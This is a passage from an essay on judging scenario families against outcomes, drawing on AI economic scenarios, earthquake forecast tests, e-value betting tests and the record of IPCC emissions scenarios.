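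Business cycles, which the model leaves out, make this worse. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path is unfolding, but other economic shocks could obscure the early signals. In the model, almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027.

We can test a claim that all three scenarios share without knowing what would have happened in the absence of AI. In each scenario, employment in office and professional work falls between mid-2026 and 2030, by 0.5, 3.9 or 21.5 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the economists who reviewed the model questioned whether these occupations will shrink at all. If AI use spreads as assumed and employment in these occupations grows by several per cent, all three scenarios will have been wrong about the direction.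 A fall of half a per cent would show very little, because an ordinary downturn could cause it.

### Scenarios without government action

The Government Office for Science's AI scenarios leave out UK policy, so the whole family depends on an assumption that will almost certainly prove false. The office warns that AI could cause serious harm without government intervention, and most of the experts it consulted for the first set agreed that intervention would be needed, according to the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

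UK policy can hardly change how capable the world's best AI systems are in 2030, so an evaluator can compare the scenarios' claims about that with the outcome as usual. The comparison is less straightforward for job losses in the UK, because retraining schemes, taxes or limits on the use of AI could all affect them.

For claims like these, it matters whether the outcome falls above or below the range. Suppose the scenarios put UK unemployment in 2030 between 5 and 12 per cent, and the government then spends heavily on retraining. If unemployment reaches 14 per cent, the family was probably too optimistic, since unemployment would presumably have been even higher without the retraining. If it is 4 per cent, the policy may have worked or the scenarios may have been too pessimistic. A figure inside the range, such as 8 per cent, is only weak evidence for the family, because unemployment might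 have been 13 per cent without the policy.

"No intervention" also needs a definition. The UK already has laws and programmes that affect AI. In the Augmented Growth scenario, international standards keep most systems secure, and the UK would presumably have to adopt those standards, which is itself a kind of intervention. I would use the policies in force when the office published the scenarios as the baseline, and count any later change as an intervention.

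### Warnings that change the outcome

Publishing a scenario can cause its assumptions to fail. If a ministry publishes a scenario with 50,000 hospital admissions and people respond by meeting less, there may be only 30,000. The scenario would be 20,000 too high if scored as a forecast, even though it may have been useful and accurate under its assumptions.

The COVID-19 hub shows that scenarios can inform decisions that affect the outcome. In two rounds, the hub warned that the Delta variant would probably cause a resurgence, and two later rounds directly informed the decision to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages. Howerton and colleagues did not measure how much the projections changed people's behaviour, so this does not prove that a warning prevented what it predicted. But after the government recommended the boosters widely, nobody could observe the scenarios in which it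 hadn't.

Warnings also create a problem for the statistical approaches, because modelling the errors works only if the conditions in each region are unrelated to the model's error there. Suppose two regions would each have 40,000 admissions if people behaved as usual. The model projects 60,000 for the north and 20,000 for the south, so its errors average zero. The projection alarms people in the north, who cut their social contacts, and the north has 25,000 admissions. People in the south behave as usual, and the south has 40,000. Rerun with the north's actual contacts, the model gives 37,500, which is 12,500 too high. Its figure for the south is still 20,000 too low. Since only the south behaved as usual, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model underestimates admissions by 20,000 when people don't react. One remedy is to compare only regions that received similar projections,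 so that differences in their behaviour have a cause other than the projections.

An issuer whose warning doesn't come true can always claim to have prevented the disaster. I would accept this claim only if there is evidence that people changed their behaviour after the warning, and if rerunning the model with their actual behaviour produces something close to what happened. Both checks require the scenario to state what behaviour it assumes and how to measure it. For example, "if the average adult still has ten close contacts a day" is specific enough, whereas "if people do nothing" is too vague.

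## How much one history can show

A single history can make a perfect forecast look bad or a bad one look fine. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for hazard maps. Such a map might show, for each place, the level that shaking should exceed about once in 500 years. Over 50 years, about 10 per cent of places should have stronger shaking than the map shows.

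Vanneste and colleagues simulated 10,000 histories of an area whose map was correct by design. In a quiet region like north-west Europe, the share averaged 10 per cent over all histories, as expected, but ranged from almost 0 to 90 per cent in single histories. Even a map that understated the hazard by 90 per cent or tripled it would go unnoticed there in fifty years of data. In a region like California, with 100 times as many earthquakes, only errors between about −20 and +30 per cent would go unnoticed.

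Scenario evaluators usually have little evidence, as in the quiet region. The outcome falls outside the range of even a perfect family of four scenarios two times in five, so one miss shows very little. An evaluator can look for further evidence in other quantities, other dates or other families built by the same process.

### More quantities

Suppose a family of four scenarios gives values for four independent quantities, and the outcome falls outside the family's range on all of them. If the scenarios and the outcome are exchangeable, the chance of this is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent, which is low enough to reject the family at the usual 5 per cent level. Three misses out of three wouldn't be enough, because the chance of that is 6.4 per cent.

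The evaluator has to count every quantity checked. With ten independent quantities, a perfect family misses four on average and has a 99.4 per cent chance of missing at least one. It takes eight misses to reject the family, since the chance of eight or more is 1.2 per cent and the chance of seven or more is 5.5 per cent.

But quantities in a scenario are rarely independent. If AI spreads faster than every member assumed, then adoption, electricity use and the revenue of AI companies may all exceed their ranges for the same reason. If four quantities always fall outside their ranges together, the chance that all four do so is 40 per cent, the same as for any one of them.

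A common formula shows how quickly dependence destroys information. If K quantities each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. The average of n independent quantities has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Ten quantities with a correlation of 0.7 are therefore equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent quantities can never exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

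The formula assumes equal variances, the same correlation for every pair, and an evaluator who cares about the average error. It doesn't give the chance that all ten quantities miss. The correlation ρ must also be measured between the errors. Two quantities can both grow every year and still have unrelated errors, so the best source for ρ is the record of earlier forecasts of the same quantities.

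### More dates

If forecast errors are independent from year to year, more dates make an evaluation much more informative. *A successful prediction of the record CO2 rise* forecasts the concentration of carbon dioxide with a range that should miss in about 4 per cent of years. The paper's calculations give a correct method a 21 per cent chance of missing at least once in five years and a 37 per cent chance in ten. A single miss in ten years would therefore be unremarkable, but an evaluator could compare the number of misses over several decades with the number expected.

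That calculation assumes a new forecast every year. The dates in a single scenario family are not separate tests in the same way, because errors persist along a path. Allen et al. point out in *Model error in weather and climate forecasting* that a climate forecast that gets the rate of warming wrong up to 2020 will probably still have it wrong in 2050, and that one that underestimates the effect of an extreme El Niño on temperature will probably underestimate its effect on rainfall as well. They conclude that each case in effect provides only one point of verification, even if it has many dimensions.

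Suppose the error in a path builds up through independent yearly steps of equal size. The errors after five and ten years then have a correlation of √(5/10), or 0.71, so by the formula above the two dates provide as much information as 1.2 independent dates. The evaluator can get more information by testing the growth between dates, because the errors in growth over the first five years and the next five would be independent. These errors are not independent if the issuer assumed the wrong growth rate, because that mistake affects both periods.

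### More families from the same process

The best evidence comes from processes that produce many families, as earthquake forecasting does. The UCERF3-ETAS model simulates how earthquakes in California trigger others. Each run produces a synthetic catalogue, a list of simulated earthquakes with their times, places and magnitudes. A forecast is a family of 100,000 such catalogues, and there is only one real catalogue to compare them with.

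In *Pseudo-prospective Evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS Forecasts During the 2019 Ridgecrest Sequence*, Savran, Werner and colleagues evaluated forecasts for the eleven weeks after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Ridgecrest. They used tests developed in the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group that organises forecasting experiments. For each week, they ranked the real earthquake catalogue among the synthetic ones on a statistic such as the number of earthquakes. They then checked, as with a rank histogram, whether the ranks over all the weeks were evenly spread.

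There were 829 earthquakes in the first week. The synthetic catalogues had a median of 925, and the middle 95 per cent of them ran from 751 to 2,482, so the real number was within that range. Over the eleven weeks, however, the real number fell near the low end too often, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that its ranks among the synthetic catalogues were evenly spread. A family of scenarios can therefore pass in a single week even though the process that generated it fails when tested over many weeks.

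Earlier CSEP tests rejected forecasts too often because they treated earthquakes as independent events, although aftershocks come in clusters. The newer tests avoid this because the synthetic catalogues contain clusters too. Dependence between the weeks is harder to avoid. Savran and colleagues treat the eleven weeks as independent, but they all belong to one aftershock sequence. If that sequence was unusually quiet for its size, it could have lowered the result in every week.

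They also tested a simpler version of the model that leaves out known faults. After the first week, the two versions had identical median numbers of earthquakes. They differed mainly in rare catalogues where a large rupture spreads along a known fault. In the first week, about 7 per cent of the full model's catalogues had such ruptures on faults like the Garlock. Until a sequence like that happens, it is hard to tell from the data which version is better. The same problem arises when two scenario families differ only in their most extreme members.

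The obvious remedy is a longer record. *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts* covers August 2008 to August 2018, with a new family of 100,000 catalogues for each day, or more than 3,600 families from one process.

### Which outcomes count as repetitions

Every earthquake is unique in some way, and so is every year of AI progress, so the evaluator has to decide which outcomes count as repetitions of the same trial. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, call this decision an experimental concept. It identifies a collection of data, some of it still in the future, that the evaluator judges to be exchangeable given certain explanatory variables. The concept has to come from outside the model. For the invented institute, it might be "electricity use by data centres five years after publication,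 in countries of similar income".

The collection then has a definite long-run frequency of misses, which the evaluator can compare with the frequency the issuer claimed. An ontological error is one that the model's stated uncertainty doesn't allow for. The choice of collection matters because different experimental concepts test different features of a model, as *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models* (Marzocchi and Jordan, 2018) shows.

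The claim may be uncertain. When several models give different probabilities for an event, Marzocchi and Montanari (2026) fit a distribution to those probabilities and test whether the observed frequency is consistent with it. This makes the test more lenient. In the earlier example of 20 families of four paths, 14 misses were enough to reject a miss rate of exactly 40 per cent. If the claim is only that the rate is about 40 per cent, give or take 15 points (a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 6), the chance of 14 or more misses is 7 per cent, which is too high to reject the process.

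Marzocchi and Montanari also warn against testing a model on the data used to build it. A flawed model can pass such a test by overfitting, so they consider only a failure informative.

### Checking results as they arrive

Evaluators rarely wait until all the outcomes are in, and ordinary significance tests don't allow for this. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test her new model after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months and tests it then, the usual p-value is invalid, because the data determined when she stopped. If she waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year may cancel out the first.

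Their solution uses e-values, which are numbers that can't be negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An e-value can be thought of as the result of a bet. The evaluator starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If it is true, the evaluator can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who reaches £20 can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, no matter how often they have checked the results.

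For ranks, the hypothesis is that all N + 1 of them are equally likely. The evaluator spreads the whole capital over the ranks before each outcome. One rule that Arnold and colleagues give is to bet on each rank the share

(k + 1) / (t + N + 1)

where t is the number of earlier outcomes and k is how many of them had that rank. When the next outcome arrives, the capital is multiplied by N + 1 times the share on the rank that occurred. This is a run for nine families of four paths:

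| Family | Rank of the outcome | Share bet on that rank | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 1.00 | £1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 2/6 | 1.67 | £1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/7 | 0.71 | £1.19 |
| 4 | 5 | 3/8 | 1.88 | £2.23 |
| 5 | 5 | 4/9 | 2.22 | £4.96 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/10 | 0.50 | £2.48 |
| 7 | 5 | 5/11 | 2.27 | £5.64 |
| 8 | 5 | 6/12 | 2.50 | £14.09 |
| 9 | 5 | 7/13 | 2.69 | £37.94 |

The evaluator can reject the process after the ninth family. Someone who suspected from the start that the paths were too low could have rejected it sooner by betting 60 per cent on rank 5 and 10 per cent on each of the other ranks. This bet multiplies the capital by 3 when rank 5 occurs and by 0.5 otherwise, and the capital passes £20 at the fifth family. But the bet loses money if the suspicion is wrong.

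An evaluator who bets everything on a miss in either direction multiplies the capital by 2.5 with each miss. Four misses in a row turn £1 into £39, which is 1 divided by the 2.6 per cent found earlier. But a single hit leaves the evaluator with nothing and ends the test, so Arnold and colleagues recommend always holding back part of the capital.

Such a test needs fewer families when the process is worse. If outcomes miss 80 per cent of the time instead of 40, an evaluator who bets on the true rate needs roughly nine families to reach £20. If outcomes miss 60 per cent of the time, the evaluator needs about 37.

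E-values can also combine evidence from several quantities. The evaluator can multiply them only if the quantities are independent, but can average them even if the quantities are dependent. Four misses with e-values of 2.5 each give 39 when multiplied and 2.5 when averaged. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) uses e-values for forecasts of several quantities at once, and discusses how to correct for trying several ways of ranking them.

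Families that look far ahead need a correction, because new ones come out before the outcomes of earlier ones are known. If an institute publishes a ten-year family every year, Arnold and colleagues would split the series into ten, each containing every tenth family. The evaluator bets on each series separately and averages the ten results. An evaluator who wants to reject at the first crossing of a threshold needs the average of the highest capital reached in each series to be at least 20 × e × ln 10, or about £125. This could take a lifetime, because each series gets a new outcome only once a decade, so questions that resolve within a year or two are far more useful.

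### Choosing between two rival families

The rank test can reject a process, but it can't show which of two families is better. A Bayes factor compares two families by dividing the probability density that one gave the outcome by the density that the other gave it. If a reader thought the two equally credible beforehand, a Bayes factor of 4 raises the first family's probability from 50 to 80 per cent.

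Families of points need the same smoothing for a Bayes factor as for the logarithmic score, and the width of the curves again decides the result. For the two families of AI adoption scenarios compared on that score, a standard deviation of 3 points gives a Bayes factor of 32 to 1 in favour of the first family, whose probability is then 97 per cent. A standard deviation of 10 points gives 1.6 to 1 in favour of the second, and the first family's probability is then 38 per cent.

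A Bayes factor is also an e-value against the family in the denominator, so a factor of 32 would be enough to reject the second family at the 5 per cent level. But the rejected hypothesis includes the narrow curves the evaluator put around the family's members, and the issuer never proposed that version. Savran and colleagues avoided smoothing operators in their tests partly because these could bias the evaluation. An evaluator who has to smooth should base the width of the curves on the errors of earlier families.

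Dependence can inflate a Bayes factor just as it inflates a count of misses. If ten quantities each favour the second family by 1.6 to 1, multiplying the ratios gives 110 to 1, which is right only if the quantities are independent. A Bayes factor that favours a family also doesn't show that the family is reliable. As Marzocchi and Montanari note, one forecast will often fit the data better than its rivals even when all are unreliable.

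### When members stop being equally plausible

Even if four paths are equally plausible when published, they don't remain so. In the invented family of data-centre paths, use reached 23 TWh in 2020, when the paths were at 17, 20, 24 and 28. A planner in 2020 had good reason to take path C more seriously than path A.

To update the weights by Bayes' rule, the planner multiplies each path's old weight by how probable the new observation would be if the future were following that path, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. This requires an assumption about how far use strays from the path it is following. The table shows two versions, both with normal errors. The CRPS is for the 2025 outcome of 34 TWh, and lower is better.

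| | A (20 TWh) | B (30 TWh) | C (40 TWh) | D (50 TWh) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 2015 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 3.75 |
| Updated in 2020, standard deviation 4 TWh | 13% | 30% | 39% | 18% | 3.19 |
| Updated in 2020, standard deviation 2 TWh | 1% | 26% | 70% | 3% | 3.53 |

Both updates improved the score. The more confident one improved it less because it relied heavily on path C, and actual use then moved closer to path B.

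The family's score is still 3.75, because the institute published the family in 2015 without knowing the figure for 2020. Credit for the improvement belongs to whoever updated the weights. The updated weights are a new forecast with a new date, so that forecast needs its own score and a reference forecast that also uses the data up to 2020.

Updating can also hide the failure of a whole family, because the weights always add up to 100 per cent, however badly all the members fit. If use had been 40 TWh in 2020, far above every path, the first method would have given path D a weight of 97 per cent, although that path was 12 TWh too low. A planner can guard against this by reserving some weight for "none of these" and giving that option its own wide distribution.

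*Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* objects to a similar practice in hazard studies, where analysts reweight alternative models after comparing them with recent observations. One objection is that analysts should not use the same data both to develop a model and to test it. Another is that reweighting lets a few years of data change conclusions about the long term. Similarly, a scenario reader who drops path D because of two quiet years also drops it for 2040.

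### Reissued families

Issuers often publish a new edition rather than only assigning new weights. This gives readers newer data, but it can also hide earlier misses. Suppose an institute publishes a range for the share of companies using AI agents in 2030 and revises it every year, and the actual share in 2030 is 60 per cent.

| Edition | Share when published | Range for 2030 | Covers 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
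| 2026 | 15% | 20 to 40% | No |
| 2027 | 22% | 25 to 45% | No |
| 2028 | 32% | 35 to 55% | No |
| 2029 | 45% | 50 to 65% | Yes |

If the institute's website shows only the latest edition, a visitor in 2030 sees a success. The full record has three misses, all on the low side, and the only hit came from a forecast made one year ahead. The three misses aren't independent, since all concern the same outcome. A fair evaluation would compare editions at equal distance from their target dates, for example by checking how often the institute's four-year ranges have covered the outcome.

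Earthquake forecasters have built the kind of record this requires. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, describe how nine research groups gave the code for 25 models to a CSEP testing centre. The centre ran the models every day without the groups' involvement, and each forecast could use data only from earthquakes that had already happened. The groups couldn't adjust their models' parameters during the experiment. The database keeps more than 50,000 dated forecasts and lists how many days each model missed.

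A process can learn from new data and still count as the same process, as long as its rule for learning stays fixed. In *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025), the researchers refitted their model before each forecast period, using only earlier earthquakes, then simulated 100,000 catalogues and archived them all openly. But they ran the experiment after the earthquakes had happened, so knowledge of the outcomes could have influenced the design.

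Scenario writers can't supply their judgement as code, and they often change their methods. The Government Office for Science rewrote all its AI scenarios between its two editions, so the two editions provide little evidence about any single process. But issuers can deposit each edition with an outside archive on the day of publication, along with the method, the exact values and a note of what changed since the last one. The archive should also keep withdrawn editions, because an e-value allows the evaluator to stop at any time but is useless if the issuer can remove families from the series after seeing how they did.

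## How past scenario families fared

Climate researchers have published families of emissions scenarios since 1990, so the oldest can be checked against about three decades of history. World emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) have mostly stayed inside the published ranges, but several of the quantities that drive emissions have moved outside theirs. All the families are checked against the same history, so the record provides far fewer independent tests than its length suggests.

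### SRES and the 1990s

The 40 SRES scenarios drew criticism soon after the IPCC published them in 2000. The statistician Ian Castles and the economist David Henderson argued that incomes in poor countries grew implausibly fast in the scenarios because SRES compared incomes at market exchange rates. Prices are lower in poor countries, so market rates understate what incomes there can buy. Purchasing power parities correct for this. In 1990, income per person in the rich OECD countries was 38 times Asia's at market rates but 8.6 times at purchasing power parity. Closing the larger gap takes much more growth, so Castles thought that SRES exaggerated future emissions.

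Nakicenovic, Grübler and other members of the SRES team replied in 2003 in *IPCC SRES Revisited*. They pointed out that the report had given both measures for all four storylines. They argued that slower growth would not simply mean lower emissions, because a poorer economy spends less on research and replaces old equipment more slowly. They also compared the scenarios with what had happened since 1990.

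Van Vuuren and O’Neill (2006), in *The consistency of IPCC’s SRES scenarios to recent literature and recent projections*, repeated the comparison with newer data. They concentrated on the four marker scenarios, one for each storyline. These are the results for the whole world:

| Change from 1990 to 2000 | SRES markers | Recorded | Position of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | +15.8 to +16.8% | +15.3% | Below all |
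| Income per person | +7 to +17% | +13% | Inside |
| Energy use | +11 to +16% | +15% | Inside |
| CO2 from energy and industry | +15% | +8 to +13% | Below |
| Sulphur dioxide | −3% | −17 to −21% | Below |

The miss on population was small, at most 100 million people out of 6.07 billion. The markers also use only three different population projections, so an outcome exchangeable with those projections would fall below all three one time in four.

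The two rows for emissions show a more serious fault. The SRES team averaged the values from its six models to get one set of emissions for 1990 and another for 2000, and used both in all 40 scenarios. It estimated the 2000 figures before that year, and for CO2 Nakicenovic and colleagues accept that this was a forecast in the traditional sense. The family therefore had no range for 2000, and every scenario shared any error in the average. For sulphur dioxide, the shared figure was between 15 and 27 per cent too high, depending on the estimate of actual emissions. Sulphur particles cool the climate, so correcting the figure would have raised the warming that the high-sulphur scenarios implied for the following decades. Reviewers of the draft had complained that sulphur emissions were too low in some of the scenarios.

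Whether the SRES figures for CO2 looked accurate depended on which emissions inventory they were compared with. Castles cited one in which emissions had grown by only 5.8 per cent, though its figures stopped in 1999. Nakicenovic and colleagues accused him of picking the source with the largest discrepancy, and noted that data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), adjusted to include cement production, gave 13.9 per cent. In 2003 the SRES level for 2000, 6,896 million tonnes of carbon, was above every inventory they examined. In 2006 it was within the range of the inventories, 6,611 to 6,973 million tonnes. Statisticians had meanwhile revised China's coal use in the late 1990s upwards. The SRES growth rate still looked too high, mainly because the figure for 1990 was too low. A resolution rule would have settled in advance which inventory to use and whether later revisions counted.

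Van Vuuren and O'Neill concluded that the inconsistencies were too small to require replacing SRES immediately. That seems fair, but the 1990s were an easy test. Most of the models used data from both 1990 and 1995, so the modellers already knew half the decade. Population in particular also changes so slowly that a ten-year projection is unlikely to be far off.

Van Vuuren and O'Neill also compared the SRES scenarios with projections that other bodies had published since. Such a comparison can show that a family leans to one side of current opinion, but that opinion can also be wrong. They found a good match overall, with some notable exceptions. One was the A1 marker, a scenario of rapid growth, whose CO2 emissions were clearly above the newer projections, especially around 2010. But actual emissions then grew so fast that critics began to call the SRES scenarios too low.

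### Three decades of emissions

The longest comparison, *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020), covers four families: the IPCC's 1990 scenarios, its 1992 scenarios, SRES, and the scenarios that replaced SRES. The replacements are the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which include RCP8.5 and describe greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which describe population, incomes and energy. The SSP baselines assume no new climate policy.

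World CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2018, about 60 per cent in total. This growth was within the ranges of the 1992 scenarios, SRES and the SSP baselines, and fairly close to the middle of each. Only the 1990 family's range was too low. Its highest scenario had emissions growing by 1.7 per cent a year from 1985 to 2020, while Pedersen and colleagues put the actual rate at 1.8 per cent. The difference compounds to only 3 or 4 per cent over 35 years, but the family had no high-emissions scenario. Its highest scenario described business as usual, and two of the other three assumed policies to reduce emissions.

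Emissions matched the scenarios well over the long run, but their growth rate varied widely. They grew slowly from 1992 to 1998, quickly from 1999 to 2012, and slowly again after that. Critics such as Castles and Henderson said the scenarios were too high when growth was slow, and other researchers said they were too low when it was fast. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues conclude in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range* that researchers should keep publishing widely spread scenarios, even though continued growth near the middle of the range would make the highest ones less likely.

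Some comparisons made during the fast spell also used the wrong range. According to Manning, Edmonds and colleagues, in *Misrepresentation of the IPCC CO2 emission scenarios*, these compared actual emissions with averages over groups of SRES scenarios. Averaging removes the extremes. In the invented family of data-centre paths, which end at 20, 30, 40 and 50 TWh, the lower pair averages 25 and the upper pair 45. An outcome of 48 would be above both averages and could look like a failure of the family, although path D reaches 50.

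Several people who helped build these families also evaluated them. Detlef van Vuuren, for example, worked on SRES and the RCPs and helped write every favourable comparison described so far. Anyone can check the figures, so this overlap is no reason to reject them, but the choice of dates and the wording of the conclusions deserve closer scrutiny.

### A total inside the range with its parts outside

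Pedersen and colleagues also split the world into OECD and non-OECD countries, and the good match largely disappeared:

| | 1992 scenarios | SRES | SSP baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| World CO2 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| CO2, OECD countries | Low end | Below all | Below all |
| CO2, other countries | Above all | Above all | High end |
| Non-fossil energy, world | Below all | Bottom edge | Inside |

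Every SRES scenario had too much growth in rich countries and too little in the rest of the world. These errors cancelled, so actual world emissions were near the middle of the scenarios' range. SRES was therefore a reasonable guide for governments planning for world emissions, but it was misleading for deciding where emissions would need to fall.

A likely cause is the movement of factories from rich countries to China, India and elsewhere. Emissions count towards the country where the factory stands, even if people in another country buy its products. Counting by consumption would add 1.3 tonnes of CO2 per person in the United States and 1.4 in the European Union. The scenario studies don't deal explicitly with trade in manufactured goods, so none of their scenarios could show this shift separately. Pedersen and colleagues say they can't establish how much of the error the shift explains.

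The 1992 scenarios all overestimated the growth of non-fossil energy. They projected growth of between 2.8 and 4.9 per cent a year, but the actual rate between 1990 and 2017 was 1.7 per cent. At the lowest projected rate, non-fossil energy would have more than doubled by 2017, whereas it rose by about 58 per cent. Nuclear power in particular fell short of most of the scenarios' projections. Fossil energy also grew by 1.7 per cent a year, so its share of total energy stayed at around 82 per cent.

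Errors can also cancel between the drivers of emissions. The Kaya identity splits CO2 emissions into four factors:

CO2 = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO2 per unit of energy

For small changes, the growth rate of emissions is roughly the sum of the growth rates of the factors. This invented case has a family of two scenarios, with growth in per cent a year:

| | Population | Income per person | Energy per unit of income | CO2 per unit of energy | CO2 |
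|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Scenario 2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | −1.8 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| Outcome | 1.2 | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Population grew faster than in either scenario, income grew more slowly, and energy use per unit of income fell less. Emissions were still between the two scenarios, so an evaluator who checked only emissions would report a success.

*IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) applied this breakdown to the recent baselines, starting in 2005. Income per person had fallen behind the baselines, and Burgess and colleagues doubt that it will catch up even by 2100. Their reasons include ageing populations, debt and the likelihood of unexpected economic crises, and they note that past economic forecasts have also tended to be too high. Crises are an example of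 a missing driver. If every scenario in a family describes smooth growth, the family leaves out the recessions that real economies go through, and its incomes will tend to be too high.

Pedersen and colleagues agree about income. They found world economic growth below the range of the SSP baselines. They also found population growth outside that range, but they describe it as above the range in one sentence and below it in the next.

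The two papers appeared within weeks of each other and seem to disagree about emissions. CU Boulder (2020), Burgess's university, announced that the high-emissions scenarios had not kept up with the slowdown in economic growth. Pedersen and colleagues found little support for the claim that scenarios systematically overestimate world emissions. Most of the difference comes from the periods and scenarios they tested. Pedersen and colleagues examined whole scenario ranges over three decades, including the boom of 1999 to 2012, while Burgess and colleagues examined baselines from 2005 onwards. Pedersen and colleagues also place emissions since 2010 near the low end of the SSP range. The later retirement of RCP8.5 as implausible fits this explanation.

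The shorter period is a fairer test of the SSPs because these scenarios start in 2005. Pedersen and colleagues remark that economic growth from 1990 to 2020 is inside the SSP range, but half of that period was over before the scenarios began. Even starting in 2005 makes for a lenient test, because the full set of SSP figures came out in 2017, the last year of the comparison, when nearly all of the outcomes had already happened. A miss on income over those years is an error in the starting point that updated data could have removed before publication.

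Climate policy makes the comparison harder still, because the baselines' main assumption is that no new climate policies are introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest treating the baselines from now on as descriptions of a world without such policies. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can test the new baselines against emissions alone.

### Energy projections and ranges that are too narrow

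Energy agencies usually publish a reference projection with a high and a low variant. A 1994 study of past errors, cited by Van Vuuren and O'Neill, found that it is not uncommon for actual developments to quickly move above or below this range.

One reason is how agencies construct the variants. In its international outlook, the US Energy Information Administration added between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points to each country's annual economic growth for the high case and subtracted the same amount for the low case. The range therefore shows how energy use responds to growth but leaves out surprises in fuel prices, technology or policy. Suppose three independent, normally distributed factors contribute equally to the error in a projection. If an agency varies one over a range that has an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value and holds the other two fixed, the resulting range for energy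 use will contain the outcome only 54 per cent of the time.

The width of a range can also depend too much on recent events. Between the 2003 and 2004 editions of the same outlook, the agency cut its central figure for annual growth in world income per person from 2.1 to 1.8 per cent and its high figure from 3.3 to 2.5, so the gap between them shrank from 1.2 percentage points to 0.7. The world economy had just gone through three slow years, but that is a weak reason to be more certain about growth over the next twenty.

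Growth assumptions have been both too low and too high. The IEA's outlooks from 1994 to 1998 assumed that the world economy would grow by around 3 per cent a year, but it grew about half a percentage point faster. Later editions started from higher figures, which the agency then had to lower. In both cases the projections seem to have followed the most recent trend and gone wrong when it changed.

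A simple remedy is to base the width on past errors, which worked well in Kaack and colleagues' test of US energy projections.

### Why surprises are missing

*Looking back on looking forward* (2009), the European Environment Agency's review of research that evaluates scenarios, found that scenarios prepare people for surprises less often than one might expect, though scenario writers often claim this benefit. It describes a commission's examination of 20 scenario studies of American national security, all of which tended to extrapolate the concerns of the day. The commission itself warned in 1999 of a large terrorist attack. Another comparison covered 22 scenario studies on various subjects. Half included some kind of sudden break, but none of the studies that relied on a formal model did.

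Models tend to project gradual change because modellers fit them to periods in which change was mostly gradual. Writers who build scenarios from a two-factor matrix fill in the four combinations and tend to discard developments that seem paradoxical or inconsistent with the matrix's logic, but some surprises are of this kind. Pedersen and colleagues note that none of the scenario families behind the IPCC's reports dealt explicitly with crises or other discontinuities and, after the COVID-19 pandemic, recommend adding some.

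Scenarios that depart from current trends do not necessarily give a family a better range if they all depart in the same direction. Income per person in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East combined grew by 1.0 per cent a year during the 1990s. In the SRES markers, it grew by roughly 1.4 to 5 per cent a year from 2000 to 2015, so growth accelerated in even the most pessimistic marker. Van Vuuren and O'Neill suggest that the SRES team underestimated the obstacles to growth in these regions, which included poor governance and the AIDS epidemic.

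Reviewers thought the 1992 scenarios had neglected the possibility that poor countries catch up, and at their request two of the four storylines explored it. Including such a world was sensible, but adding a marker in which the region stagnated would have taken little extra work and made the family more useful to anyone planning for that region.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

The European Environment Agency found very little evidence that scenarios improve decisions. An issuer who accepts all these failures but defends scenarios on that ground still needs such evidence. The agency's review was not exhaustive, but it covers 52 books, papers and reports, found through a wide search for work on whether and how scenarios help.

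Only one of these studies measured the effect on an organisation's performance. It compared firms in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, and found that those which used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. This correlation doesn't establish that scenarios raised profits, because profitable firms can more easily afford scenario planning, and well-run firms may be better at both planning and making money.

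Other studies measured what participants thought. One asked people to rate their own skills in discussing strategy before and after a scenario project, and the ratings went up. Another followed managers and other interested parties at a Californian water agency through several workshops. By the end, they understood the risks of climate change better and had changed their views on how to respond. These effects are real, but people can learn a lot from scenarios that later prove badly wrong.

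The review found no study that checked how robust strategies, meaning those that perform well across many futures, had worked out for organisations that used scenarios to choose them. This conclusion is more credible because Robert Lempert, who co-wrote the review, developed methods for finding such strategies and had reason to hope for a better result.

People working on a project may disagree about what its scenarios mean. Researchers who observed a Dutch planning institute found that its staff understood the two axes of their scenario matrix in three contradictory ways. The institute continued despite this disagreement and treated the axes differently in different publications. An evaluator who scored only one of these publications could reach a verdict that some of the staff would reject.

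Policymakers are the most important users of climate scenarios, but their views of scenarios still seem to be understudied. Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues make this point in *Science-policy*, which surveyed the officials who serve as their countries' contact points in the United Nations climate process. Of the 278 officials, 57 responded, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

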